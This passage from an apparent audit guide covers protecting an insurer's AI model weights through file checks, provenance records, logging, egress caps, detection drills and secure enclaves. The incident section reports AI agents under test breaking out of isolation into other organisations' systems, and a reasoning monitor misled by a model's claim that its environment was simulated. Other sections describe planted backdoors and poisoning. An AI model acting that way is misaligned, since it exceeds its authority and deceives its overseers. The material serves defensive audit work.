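A digest confirms that the insurer received a particular file, but that file may be dangerous to open. Developers have often distributed weights in Pickle, a Python file format. A Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding data. Those instructions can call other functions, so someone could use them to run a program as soon as the machine loads the weights. The program would have the permissions of the insurer's serving system, including permission to decrypt the model.

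The software should therefore verify a Pickle file before loading it, and the company should avoid the format where it can. Safetensors is safer because it stores the weights as plain numbers, with a short header giving each table's name, size and position, and has no instructions to execute. However, a backdoored model works just as well in Safetensors. Other files in the release also need attention, since some packages include Python scripts that the loading software will run if a setting permits it. Fogel and colleagues also refer to their earlier work on backdoors hidden in chat templates, which are text files that no weights format protects.

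Scanners that look for signs of malicious code in model files can filter out known attacks, but an attacker can write code that they don't recognise. Researchers at the security company F5 Labs warn against treating a model repository's scans as a guarantee of safety, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. These scanners are also unlikely to find a backdoor in the weights, because it consists only of numbers rather than executable code.

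An auditor can start by listing the file types on the serving and training machines and asking why the company still needs each Pickle file. The names of these files often end in .pkl, .pt, .pth or .bin. Recent versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, block most Pickle instructions by default, but a programmer can turn this protection off. The auditor can test the setting with a harmless file that tries to create an empty document when loaded. If the document appears, the protection did not block the file's instructions, and a malicious file could do much more than create a document.

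If a model is available only in Pickle format, the insurer can convert it on an isolated machine that stores no passwords and has no network connection. The converted files will have new digests even if every weight is the same, so someone has to compare the weights with the originals table by table before approving the new files.

### Tracing a model through fine-tuning, merging and compression

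A digest can't show that two models are related. Fine-tuning, merging an adapter and compressing a model all produce files with new digests. Sabotage does too, so a new digest doesn't show whether a change was authorised. To connect the versions, the insurer needs a provenance record for each step. The record gives the digests of the inputs and outputs, the version of the script, the settings, the date and the person responsible. Whoever approves the step signs the record so that later edits to it can be detected.

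The auditor follows these records backwards from the model in use to the developer's original release. Each step's inputs should match the previous step's outputs. Where they don't, either a record is missing or someone changed the files between the two steps. How well the auditor can test a record depends on the step:

| Step | What the record should identify | Strongest practical test |
|---|---|---|
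| Download | Developer, version and source | Compare the files with the developer's signed manifest |
| Fine-tuning | Base model, training data, script and settings | Compare the record with the training logs and stored checkpoints |
| Merging an adapter | Base model and adapter | Repeat the merge and compare the result |
| Compression | Original model, software version and settings | Repeat the compression and compare the result |

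Merging and compression are mostly fixed arithmetic, so the auditor can often reproduce the result exactly with the same software and settings. To check the unregistered 35 GB compressed copy found in the insurer's registry storage during the search, the auditor would run the engineer's script on the approved model. If the output's digest matches the copy's, the copy is what the engineer claims it is. Rounding on different hardware can cause small differences. If the auditor accepts these, somebody could hide a small malicious change among them, so it is better to repeat the step on the original type of hardware than to allow a generous tolerance.

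Fine-tuning is harder to reproduce, because small differences in rounding and timing can build up over a long run. Digests still help if engineers deliberately left part of the model unchanged. Gan and Ghodsi provide a separate digest for each layer for this purpose. If the record for an 80-layer model lists only the last 20 layers as trained, the other 60 should match the base model exactly.

Some models arrive with no reliable history. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) points out that a publisher's identity doesn't establish a model's technical origin. For example, Composer 2, a coding model from the US company Cursor, was partly based on the Chinese model Kimi 2.5, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). Cisco suggests that buyers could require and verify a bill of materials, which lists the models and other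 components used to make the model.

Cisco's toolkit assesses whether two models share an origin. It first compares their architecture and other descriptive data. If these are inconclusive, it looks for patterns in the weights that usually survive fine-tuning, such as the relationships between the numbers that represent different word fragments. The first stage treats models with identical architecture specifications as related, which could mislead an auditor because developers can train two models separately with the same architecture. It is therefore worth comparing the weights as well.

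The toolkit could reveal that a supplier's "original" model is a modified copy of another, but it is much less useful for detecting tampering. It relies on features that further training leaves largely intact, so the insurer's approved model and a sabotaged copy would both look related to the same base model.

Even authorised conversions need testing. Schulz and colleagues cite a study of an ONNX optimisation tool in which about 9% of optimisations crashed or produced an invalid model, and nearly 30% of classification models differed in accuracy afterwards. A complete provenance record would show that the insurer had used such a tool, but the insurer would still have to check that the converted model assesses claims as accurately as the original.

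### Provenance before behaviour

Under guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, the insurer would trace its base model's origin before testing it. Scovetta (2026) announced the companies' joint paper on 16 October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security, the paper advises companies to confirm cryptographically that they have the files the developer published before they test how the model behaves, because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk.

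This order makes sense because test results apply only to the files tested. Suppose the insurer tested a model on 5,000 old claims in February and approved it. If the test report doesn't include the manifest's digest, nobody can prove in October that the model in service is the one that passed. Adding the digest takes a minute, and the auditor can check every approval in the year for the digest.

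If the developer of the insurer's base model never signed the release, the insurer can record the files' digests on the day of download and compare them with those of a copy from another source, ideally the developer's own site. Matching digests make tampering at one of the sources less likely, though both copies could come from the same altered original. The insurer can use the recorded digests to detect later changes, but the risk that the original was altered remains.

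Help Net Security also describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to plant a backdoor in Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the researchers ran the model through OpenAI's Codex coding tool, the trigger caused it to leak a project's credentials. If someone offered this copy as Alibaba's original, a comparison with Alibaba's files would expose it. If the attacker instead published it under a new name as an improved version, the files would match the attacker's own manifest, and the buyer would have to decide whether to trust the publisher.

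Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend that, after checking a model's origin, companies keep watching for new variants, changes to the repositories that distribute models, and newly reported vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that NVIDIA followed the paper on 1 December with Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for testing models and reducing the risks found. These tools address a model's behaviour, so an unsigned model that did well on them would still have an unverified origin.

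### When a valid signature is misleading

Anyone who steals the approver's private key can sign an altered model, and the serving system will accept it. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) notes the same limit for keys kept in secure hardware, since a signature made with an extracted key looks exactly like an authorised one. The auditor can look for misuse by comparing the key service's record of signatures with the list of releases. If the insurer released four versions in the year but the record shows five signed manifests, someone has to explain the fifth. This test will miss signatures made elsewhere with a copied key, because the key service would have no record of them.

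If the insurer suspects that its signing key was stolen, it has to stop its serving machines from trusting the key and check every release signed since the earliest possible date of the theft. Internal audit's own record of manifest digests would help, because it shows which manifests existed before that date. The auditor can rehearse the response by withdrawing a test key and timing how long both serving machines take to reject it.

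Signatures also don't protect weights after the software has loaded them. An administrator who can write to a serving machine's memory could change the model there while every file on disk still matched its signature. If the machine runs for 90 days without a restart, the check made at loading is 90 days old. A restart replaces the altered weights with verified ones, but it may also erase evidence of the change, and whoever made the change can repeat it if they still have access. Hardware attestation can strengthen the evidence of what the machine loaded, but it doesn't address changes made later.

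The hardest case is a model that was already malicious when someone signed it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider poisoned training data the main route for attacks on the integrity of frontier models. They cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They also describe how a security researcher placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and how that text let users bypass the model's safeguards. Comparing a download of R1 with DeepSeek's release would not have revealed the problem, because the files would have matched.

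If Banerjee and Aarne are right about the main route, file checks address only part of the threat to frontier models. They are still necessary, because without them an attacker with write access could alter the weights unnoticed instead of poisoning data. Banerjee and Aarne propose protecting the weights with access controls, tamper-proof logs and programmes against insider threats. They also call for filters that detect poisoned data, auditable records of the data a developer used and its sources, inspection of the finished model, and monitoring during use.

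With little extra work, the insurer can add digests of its fine-tuning data to the provenance record. An auditor could then tell whether anyone altered the approved set of past claims before training. The digests wouldn't reveal problems already in the claims when the insurer approved them. If a repair garage had been submitting inflated bills for years and staff had marked them as genuine, the insurer would have trained its model to accept them, and every file would still match its manifest.

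## Logs, alerts and incidents: whether copying or tampering would be noticed

Because copying leaves the weight files unchanged, evidence of it has to come from records of what people and programs did.

The auditor can report that the insurer's missing checkpoint was deleted, but nobody can now establish whether someone copied it first, because the insurer lacks the necessary records. According to the storage log, an engineer's account deleted the file on 20 March, and the engineer remembers clearing some space. The insurer only began logging reads in May. (Many storage services leave read logging off by default because it produces so many entries.) The key service would have recorded anyone who decrypted the checkpoint, but the insurer kept those records for only 90 days.

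### Which events to record

The Cloud Security Alliance expects a company to write down which events it logs and to review the list at least once a year. The list should cover failed actions as well as successful ones. For weights, these events matter most:

| Event | What the record could reveal |
|---|---|
| Read of a weight file | Copying |
| Write or deletion | Tampering, or a checkpoint that somebody removed |
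| Use of a key | Decryption by an account that had no reason to open the model |
| Change of permissions | Access that someone granted for an hour and then withdrew |
| Model load | A model running on an unexpected machine |
| Version switch | The return of a retired release |
| Export | The destination and size of data leaving the network |
| Change to logging | An attempt to hide any of the above |

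Each record needs the time, the account, the type of event and its source. The alliance also wants logs tied to a specific model version. Without the version, a "model loaded" entry doesn't help an auditor find out which weights were used to answer claims on a given day.

Changes to logging should trigger an immediate alert. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a security research group, links the protection of audit records to a family of attacks called "Impair Defenses", which includes disabling a machine's event log. A thief with the right permissions could turn off read logging, copy the insurer's weights and turn logging back on 20 minutes later, leaving only two settings changes in the storage log.

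### Testing scope, completeness and clocks

To test the scope, the auditor carries out each of the eight actions on a dummy model, notes the times and then looks for the matching log entries. If only the read is missing, the auditor has found a gap that reading the logging policy would not have shown. The auditor should repeat the read by every route, because a log of the registry's storage won't record someone copying the files from a serving machine's disk.

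This test covers only the auditor's own actions. To check whether the log omits anyone else's, the auditor can compare it with a second log that records the same activity independently. Suppose the insurer's model has 28 files and the storage service requests a key for each one it reads, so that reading the whole model adds 28 entries to both the storage log and the key service's log. In one week, the storage log shows 224 reads, equal to eight full copies, which match seven nightly backups and one approved transfer. The key service's log shows 252 requests, equal to nine copies. Someone has to explain why the storage log is missing 28 reads, the number needed to copy the whole model once.

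A cloud customer can test only part of the logging system. The Cloud Security Alliance's advice on cloud monitoring makes the provider responsible for the logging infrastructure and for synchronising its services' clocks, while customers have to configure their own side properly. The insurer's auditor can test the customer's settings but has to rely on the provider's audit reports for the rest.

The systems' clocks need to agree because the order of events can decide whether an action was authorised. If the approval system shows a manager approving a copy at 14:05 and the storage log shows the copy starting at 14:02, either the engineer started before getting approval or one of the clocks is wrong. To check the clocks, the auditor can read a dummy file, which should leave entries in both the storage log and the key log, and compare the times. A difference of a second or two is harmless here,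 but a difference of three minutes could make an approved copy look unauthorised, or the reverse.

CIS, a US non-profit that publishes security benchmarks, measures clock management as the percentage of logging systems that use at least two approved time sources. If nine of the insurer's 12 systems do, the result is 75%. The measure covers only configuration, so a system could pass and still have the wrong time.

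Logging can also stop by accident, for example when a disk fills up. An empty log looks much like one from a day with little activity, so the alliance wants the company to notify the responsible person immediately when monitoring fails. The auditor can test this by stopping the logging program on a test machine and checking who responds. If nobody has noticed by the next morning, a logging failure on a serving machine could also go unnoticed.

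### Protecting the log from the people it covers

An administrator who can copy the weights and edit the log can remove the evidence of the copying. GovTech Singapore's *Logging and Monitoring*, a set of controls for government systems, tells agencies to send logs to a separate system or account as soon as possible after each event. If the insurer's serving machines forward their logs every five minutes, an administrator could copy the 35 GB compressed model and delete the local entries before they were sent.

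The separate system needs its own administrators. The auditor exports the list of accounts that can change or delete logs, compares it with the list of everyone who can read or change the weights, and records any name on both as a finding. If the insurer has too few staff to avoid every overlap, it could pay an outside security firm to hold a second copy of the logs.

Write-once storage protects logs further because nobody can alter or delete a log entry until a set period has passed. Some services offer a weaker mode in which certain administrators can override the lock. The auditor should therefore try to delete a test entry from the most powerful account available. The attempt should fail and produce an alert.

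A hash chain makes deletions detectable even if someone gets past these restrictions. The logging software calculates a value for each entry from the new event and the previous entry's value:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), event_i)

A real log would use a function such as SHA-256 for H. For a calculation on paper, H can multiply the previous value by 7, add a number that stands for the event, and keep the last two digits. The starting value is 0.

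| Entry | Event | Event number | Calculation | Chain value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The backup software reads the weights | 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | An engineer's account copies all 28 files | 35 | 7 × 12 + 35 = 119 | 19 |
| 3 | An administrator restarts a server | 48 | 7 × 19 + 48 = 181 | 81 |

If the engineer deletes entry 2, anyone who checks the chain will calculate the restart's value from entry 1 and get 7 × 12 + 48 = 132, whose last two digits are 32. The recorded value is 81, so something between the two entries is missing or altered.

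The engineer could cover this up by replacing 81 with 32, which would make the two remaining entries a valid chain. Deleting entries from the end is even easier, because the earlier values don't depend on them. Both tricks fail if someone else holds a copy of the latest value, 81, where the engineer can't reach it. Internal audit could keep that copy with its own record of manifest digests.

The company has to save that outside value often. If it does so once an hour, an intruder can copy the weights just after one value is saved and rewrite the log before the next. The chain also can't reveal an event that the software never recorded or restore a deleted entry, so the company still needs complete logging and a second copy of the log.

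### How quickly the weights can leave

Regular log review, though usually advised, is of little use when a thief can copy out the insurer's full model in about 19 minutes and the compressed version in less than five. If somebody reviews the log every hour on the hour and the thief starts at a random moment, a review falls during the copying only 31% of the time for the full model and 8% for the compressed version. Even then, the reviewer would have to recognise the theft and stop it within minutes.

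An egress limit gives the company more time by capping how much data can leave the network:

| What the thief copies | At 1 gigabit per second | With a cap of 10 GB per day |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, 140 GB | 19 minutes | 14 days |
| Compressed model, 35 GB | Under 5 minutes | 3.5 days |
| Adapter, 0.55 GB | Under 5 seconds | Under 5 seconds |

The cap doesn't slow copying of the adapter, because the whole adapter fits into one day's allowance. A serving machine can have a much lower cap, since it sends out only short answers. If the insurer's model assesses 10,000 claims a day and each answer is 2 KB, the answers come to 20 MB a day. With a cap of 100 MB a day, copying out the full model would take 1,400 days, and copying out the adapter would take five and a half.

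The 14 days help only if somebody notices during that time. A thief who knows that an alert goes off at 10 GB can send 9 GB a day and finish in 16 days. The company should therefore also add up the traffic to each destination over a month or more.

Caps can fail in other ways. If the insurer caps each machine at 10 GB a day and the thief controls all three machines that serve the model, the thief can copy all the weights in less than five days. The nightly backup needs an exemption because it sends 140 GB at a time, and anyone who can change the backup's destination can use that exemption. Copying to a portable drive avoids the network altogether, and a transfer to another customer's account at the same cloud provider may never cross the insurer's own network.

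Approved services are a less obvious gap. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly isolated environment reached the internet through an internal service that supplied the software packages they needed. OpenAI says it is now restricting outbound traffic to a small set of approved destinations, closing indirect routes through shared services and adding detection of unusual traffic volumes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar policy of blocking all outbound traffic from the company's computing clusters by default.

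An auditor can test the cap by sending a 12 GB dummy file out of the network and checking that the transfer stops at 10 GB. The auditor should then test indirect routes. If a serving machine can send the file to the package service, and the package service can send it to the internet, the cap on the serving machine offers little protection.

### A live detection test

Auditors can stage a theft to find out whether staff would notice a real one. Someone senior agrees to the test in writing, but the people on duty don't know about it. The auditor uses a dummy model the same size as the real one, so no real weights are at risk. One person who knows about the exercise has to be available throughout, to step in if staff are about to shut down the claims system or call the police.

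The test has two parts. In the first, an engineer's account reads all 28 dummy files at an unusual hour from a machine it has never used before. In the second, the auditor changes one byte in a stored test copy. For each, the auditor measures the time from the action to the alert, from the alert to a decision that it is serious (triage), and from the decision to the moment the account or file is blocked (containment). The results might look like this:

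| Test | Alert | Triage | Containment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual read, Tuesday 11:00 | 4 min | 9 min | 5 min | 18 min |
| Unusual read, Sunday 03:00 | 4 min | 51 min | 12 min | 67 min |
| Changed byte, Wednesday 14:00 | 2 min | 20 min | 6 min | 28 min |

On Tuesday the staff would have stopped the full copy less than a minute before it finished, when nearly all of it had already gone, and they would have been too late to stop the compressed version. On Sunday they would have been too late for both. The alert was equally fast each time and the delay came from waiting for a person, so a better detection tool would not fix the problem.

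The insurer could have the system automatically suspend any account that triggers the alert. That would cut the response to about four minutes, but a false alarm could lock out an engineer during a repair. The insurer could also limit the storage's network connection to 100 megabits per second. At that speed, the full copy takes just over three hours and the compressed one 47 minutes, which is long enough to respond on a Tuesday but not on a Sunday. It would probably be best to combine the two measures, with automatic suspension only outside working hours.

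Staff have a different deadline for the changed byte, which they need to catch before a serving machine next loads the file. If the write triggered the alert, the company can respond within minutes, but if the digest check at loading triggered it, the file may have been wrong for weeks, and the auditor should ask why nobody noticed the write.

Three successful tests would not prove much, because a failure rate as high as 63% would still be plausible by the formula for clean samples. The auditor should therefore also read the year's alerts and check how staff handled them. The Cloud Security Alliance asks for evidence that someone reviewed each anomaly and took timely action. If staff closed 900 alerts in a month with the note "expected behaviour", they may have stopped reading them.

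A decoy can reduce false alarms. The insurer could store a file called "claims-model-final" that no person or program has any reason to open, and treat every read as suspicious. This won't catch an engineer who knows which file is real. OpenAI is adding similar tripwires, and automated tests that regularly check whether its controls still work.

### Delayed detection at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies disclosed serious security incidents in the summer of 2026. In each case, AI models that a company was testing for hacking skills gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The incidents were not thefts of model weights, but they are relevant because they show how long unauthorised activity can continue when a company has logs and even alerts.

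At OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to a test in progress, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an internal service failed, responders investigating another alert found that someone had taken over the service. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and testing resumed on 7 July. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

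Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, unaware of its own role. A further alert came on 19 July. OpenAI first connected its agents with the attack on 20 July, partly because credentials in its files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's account as a failure to notice or act on several warnings.

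The first alert came two weeks before the break-in, so the failure was more in triage than in detection. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have called in the security team more than a day before Hugging Face was breached. This may be right, but it is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight. The June alert had also reached staff, so whether a day's warning would have helped depends on how they responded.

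OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. A clear default like this would probably have changed the decision in June. The insurer could adopt the same rule with shorter time limits, because these add up to an hour and a full copy of its weights takes less than 20 minutes.

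Containment also depended on knowing where the models were. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work with the model family involved and locked down the weights. It then found another checkpoint with little traffic from the same family and shut it down on 29 July.

Anthropic found three incidents by searching old records. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to begin a review on 23 July. The review covered 141,006 test runs and had identified the incidents by the next day, the earliest dating from April. Anthropic says that it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact, and that monitoring them in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

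Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. A company therefore shouldn't count on the victim, or anyone else, to report an intrusion.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic found a set of runs that its review had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these, or about 2%, for a second review by its Claude model. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

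The fourth incident is a good example of what an auditor can miss when the list of records is incomplete. If the insurer had a delay similar to that incident's seven-month gap, its 90 days of key records would have expired long before anyone looked, so keeping them for at least a year seems sensible. The storage cost is trivial, at perhaps a few hundred bytes an entry.

Automated reviewers can be misled by the reasoning of the model they monitor. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed one of the incidents because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated. The company's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. If the insurer uses an AI tool to review its coding agent's actions, the tool should judge the commands the agent ran without relying on the agent's explanation.

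Outsiders have had difficulty checking these accounts. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate its assurances about safeguards while it withheld the logs. Anthropic has published one transcript and agreed to give METR wide-ranging access. An internal auditor should also ask for the original logs, because a summary from the security team contains only what the team found.

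### Imitating the model through its answers

Someone can capture much of a model's value by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. This does not require access to the original model's files, so the storage log shows nothing unusual.

Distillation is common and often legitimate. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) gave the example of Google, which distils its larger Gemini models into the cheaper Flash series. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). CNAS (2026), a US think tank, cites an April White House memorandum which found that foreign entities, mainly based in China, were carrying out adversarial distillation deliberately and on an industrial scale.

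In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had sent its Claude model 16 million queries. *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation* (Maldonado) describes the likely purpose as training a competing model. The accounts averaged 667 queries each, which a busy customer could match. The Institute for Law & AI points out that any legitimate user could get the same kind of answers. Because each account may look normal by itself, a company has to look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details or similar questions.

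The Cloud Security Alliance expects query logs to record the user, application, time and model version, and to cover indirect use through other software. At the insurer, these logs would contain claimants' personal details, so they would need protection too. The auditor can send 2,000 queries in an hour from a test account and see whether anyone responds. A response would show that the insurer can detect a clumsy attempt to copy the model, but a fraud ring could spread its queries across many accounts. If imitating the model took 50,000 answers, a ring with 100 stolen accounts could collect them in 50 days by adding ten queries a day to each.

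Limiting what a query can achieve would work better. If the serving system accepts only claims that already exist in the claims database, a thief can't submit thousands of invented ones. The insurer can also show its staff a flag instead of a numerical fraud score, which gives someone trying to copy the model less to learn from. The auditor can test the first measure by submitting a made-up claim number.

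RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical countermeasures are unlikely to remove the incentive for distillation, even if they raise its cost or lower the quality of the resulting models, and that broader policy tools might be needed. RAND is concerned with the American lead in frontier models, where the imitator may be a well-funded competitor. A fraud ring has less money and more alternatives, so modest obstacles may deter it, though this is a guess.

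## Secure enclaves and other protection for weights in use

Encryption in storage stops protecting the weights once the serving system decrypts them for use. They are then unencrypted in the machine's main memory, on the link to the GPU and in the GPU's own memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) names several parties that could read them there, including the host's operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one computer into several virtual machines), another customer on the same machine and someone with physical access.

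A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is meant to shut these parties out. The hardware isolates the enclave so that even the machine's administrators can't read its memory. At the insurer, seven administrators can read the serving machines' memory, and four of them have no permission to open the stored files.

### How an enclave gets the key

If the insurer ran its model in an enclave, loading would typically work like this:

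1. The processor starts a virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the host's operating system and hypervisor never receive.
2. As the software loads, the processor computes a digest of it, called a measurement.
3. The insurer's key service sends a random number. The processor signs a report that contains this number, the measurement, the firmware versions and whether debugging is on. This signed report is the attestation.
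4. The key service traces the signature back to the manufacturer's certificate and compares the report with a policy that the insurer wrote.
5. If everything matches, the key service releases the decryption key in a form that only this enclave can open.
6. The software in the enclave decrypts the weights, checks them against the signed manifest and loads them.

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine in this way, and Intel's older SGX protects part of a program. Large models also need a GPU, and NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode produce their own signed report. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting the properties of generative models, assumes that the GPU's hardware can be trusted but that its connection to the virtual machine is untrusted by default. The virtual machine first has to obtain the GPU's report and confirm that the GPU's firmware and mode are as expected.

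The protection differs from place to place:

| Where the weights are | Protection with an enclave |
|---|---|
| Disk | Ordinary storage encryption, as long as the software never saves a decrypted copy |
| Main memory | Encrypted by the processor |
| Link between processor and GPU | Encrypted |
| Links between GPUs | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Access control, but probably no encryption |

Published descriptions disagree about the last row. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. *CloakLM* (2026) describes them as unencrypted but protected by an access control, because encrypting that memory would slow every calculation too much. Sources also disagree about tampering with main memory. Asad and Grunseid expect the hardware to detect it, but *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers dropped this guarantee when they moved enclaves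 from PCs to servers. Chuang and colleagues attacked real machines, while Asad and Grunseid measured speed and assumed the security worked. An auditor should check both points in the manufacturer's documentation for the exact model in use.

An enclave also leaves the insurer with several parties to trust. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, says users must trust AMD's manufacturing, its handling of the root keys and its firmware. The owner of the weights must also trust whoever houses the machine not to attack the chips physically. In a cloud, the company that houses the machine usually also runs the hypervisor, so the customer relies on it for physical security while using the enclave to guard against its hypervisor. In the insurer's own server room, the administrators whom the enclave excludes may well have physical access to the machine.

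### Checking the attestation

A green "attested" label on the serving team's dashboard is weak evidence, because the auditor can't see what the dashboard checked. The auditor should choose a new random number, request an attestation report that contains it and verify the report on a separate computer with the manufacturer's tools. Without the new number, someone could present an old report from before the machine was altered.

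The auditor next checks whether the report covers the weights. The measurement at launch often includes only the software, since the weights are loaded from storage afterwards. The insurer can fix this by putting the manifest's digest in the measured configuration, or by having the software add the digest to a later report. To test this, the auditor loads two approved versions of the model in turn, using the same software, and compares the reports. If the measurements are identical, the attestation can't show which weights are running.

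The auditor can run the other tests with a dummy key:

| Subject | Test | Result that would be a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Key-release policy | Export the accepted measurements and the names of everyone who can edit them | The policy accepts retired software, or a developer of the serving software can edit it |
| Debug setting | Request the key from an enclave with debugging on | Key released |
| Firmware | Request the key from a machine with an outdated version | Key released |
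| Revocation | Mark a test machine as revoked and request the key | Key released |
| GPU | Submit a report from another machine's GPU | Key released |

Satisfying the policy also needs to be the only way to obtain the key. At the insurer, 16 identities can already use the master key under their own accounts. If they keep that permission, attestation only adds a seventeenth way to obtain the key.

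Debug mode deserves attention because engineers have a legitimate reason to turn it on. Confidential mode disables the usual tools for finding out why a GPU is slow, and Asad and Grunseid had to enable the GPU's debug mode to trace individual operations. An engineer who does the same may forget to turn it off.

A firmware version number may not show whether a machine has a security fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), a security bulletin published on 11 August, describes a flaw that could let someone run their own code on the security processor, which produces AMD's attestations. For the EPYC 7003 series, the fix is in firmware package MilanPI 1.0.0.J1, but according to the bulletin the boot loader's version number did not change, so a policy that checks only that number would accept machines without the fix. For each fixed version, the bulletin also lists a bit in the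 platform information that the auditor can check.

A stolen signing secret is a more serious problem. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on the same processor series. The attack extracted the secret that the chip uses to derive its attestation keys. Someone with that secret could probably sign a report that lists newer firmware than the machine has. Updating the firmware would not solve this, so the insurer would have to stop trusting the individual chip. The auditor can ask who would make that decision and how quickly the key service would apply it.

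### Routes around the enclave

A company can pass all these tests and still serve the model on an ordinary machine. The insurer might have a spare server without an enclave that takes over when attestation fails, or a test server that was left out of the project. A simple check is to compare the number of claims processed with the number of answers in the enclave's log. If the insurer processed 10,000 claims yesterday and the log shows 9,400 answers, something else answered the other 600.

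This problem is harder for large developers because they use several kinds of chip. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a personal blog post by elsiejang1, reports that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing and that Anthropic deployed models on TPUs as well as on NVIDIA's and Amazon's chips. A thief can target whichever chip is least protected. An auditor would learn nothing about the other machines from an attestation from the NVIDIA ones, however well verified.

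### What a valid attestation leaves open

The AMD primer states the main limit: "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." If the serving software has a flaw that lets a specially written request read any file, the enclave will still run that software, and an ordinary answer can contain the weights. Software may also write the contents of its memory to an unprotected disk after a crash. If the approved software includes a remote login, an administrator can log in to the enclave while every measurement still matches. The auditor should ask for a list of the programs in the enclave and the reason each one is needed.

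The weights may also contain a backdoor, which neither a valid attestation nor a valid signature can rule out. Banerjee and Aarne point out that poisoned training data leaves no obvious trace in the finished model, whereas security tools can flag a change to program code.

Like the digest check at loading, the measurement dates from launch, so the insurer should ask for a new report at every restart.

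### Effect on speed

Measured slowdowns from this protection vary considerably, mainly because researchers used different software and different measures. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that protection on NVIDIA's H100 reduced throughput, the amount of text a machine produces per second, by 4–8%. The loss shrank as the machine handled longer requests or more of them at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that users waited 21–30% longer for answers. Asad and Grunseid tested a later chip, the B200, by running the same models on the same machine with protection on and off.

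| Hardware and work | Measure | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| H100, answering requests (Chrapek and colleagues) | Throughput | 4–8% |
| H100, answering requests (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference*) | Waiting time | 21–30% |
| B200, well-configured software (Asad and Grunseid) | Throughput | About 1–3% |
| B200, one GPU with unmodified software (Asad and Grunseid) | Throughput | 34–39% |
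| Eight B200s, training (Asad and Grunseid) | Throughput | 10–13% |

The slowdown on the B200 varies widely because the encrypted channel adds about 12 microseconds each time the processor hands the GPU a piece of work, and the number of pieces depends on the software. In one test the software handed over about 185 pieces for every step of text generation. This added 2.2 milliseconds to a step that took 4.5 milliseconds unprotected, making it about 50% longer. Software that bundles the pieces avoids most of this delay. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so their best figures are worth confirming, though they also published unfavorable ones.

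The insurer's 140 GB model would fit on a single B200, which has 183 GB of usable memory. Using one GPU would avoid the need to encrypt traffic between GPUs, which slows a model more when its answers are short. On eight GPUs, Asad and Grunseid measured a 14.4% performance loss with answers of 256 tokens and about 1% with answers of 2,048. On one GPU, a compressed model with 72 billion weights lost almost nothing in most tests and 6.5% in the worst. Loading data onto the GPU was about 15 times slower, which would add perhaps 37 seconds per restart for the insurer's weights. Some of that delay could overlap with the 70 seconds the insurer's disks already need to read the files.

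If management rejects an enclave as too slow, the auditor can ask how the team measured the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid once measured a 16% slowdown for a workload when the true figure was 2%, because an earlier test had left the GPU in a faulty state.

### Physical attacks on enclaves

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. All three cost much less than many people had assumed. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

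| Attack | Memory type | Equipment | Enclaves affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Intel SGX | Protected data, inferred from repeated encrypted values |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Protected data |
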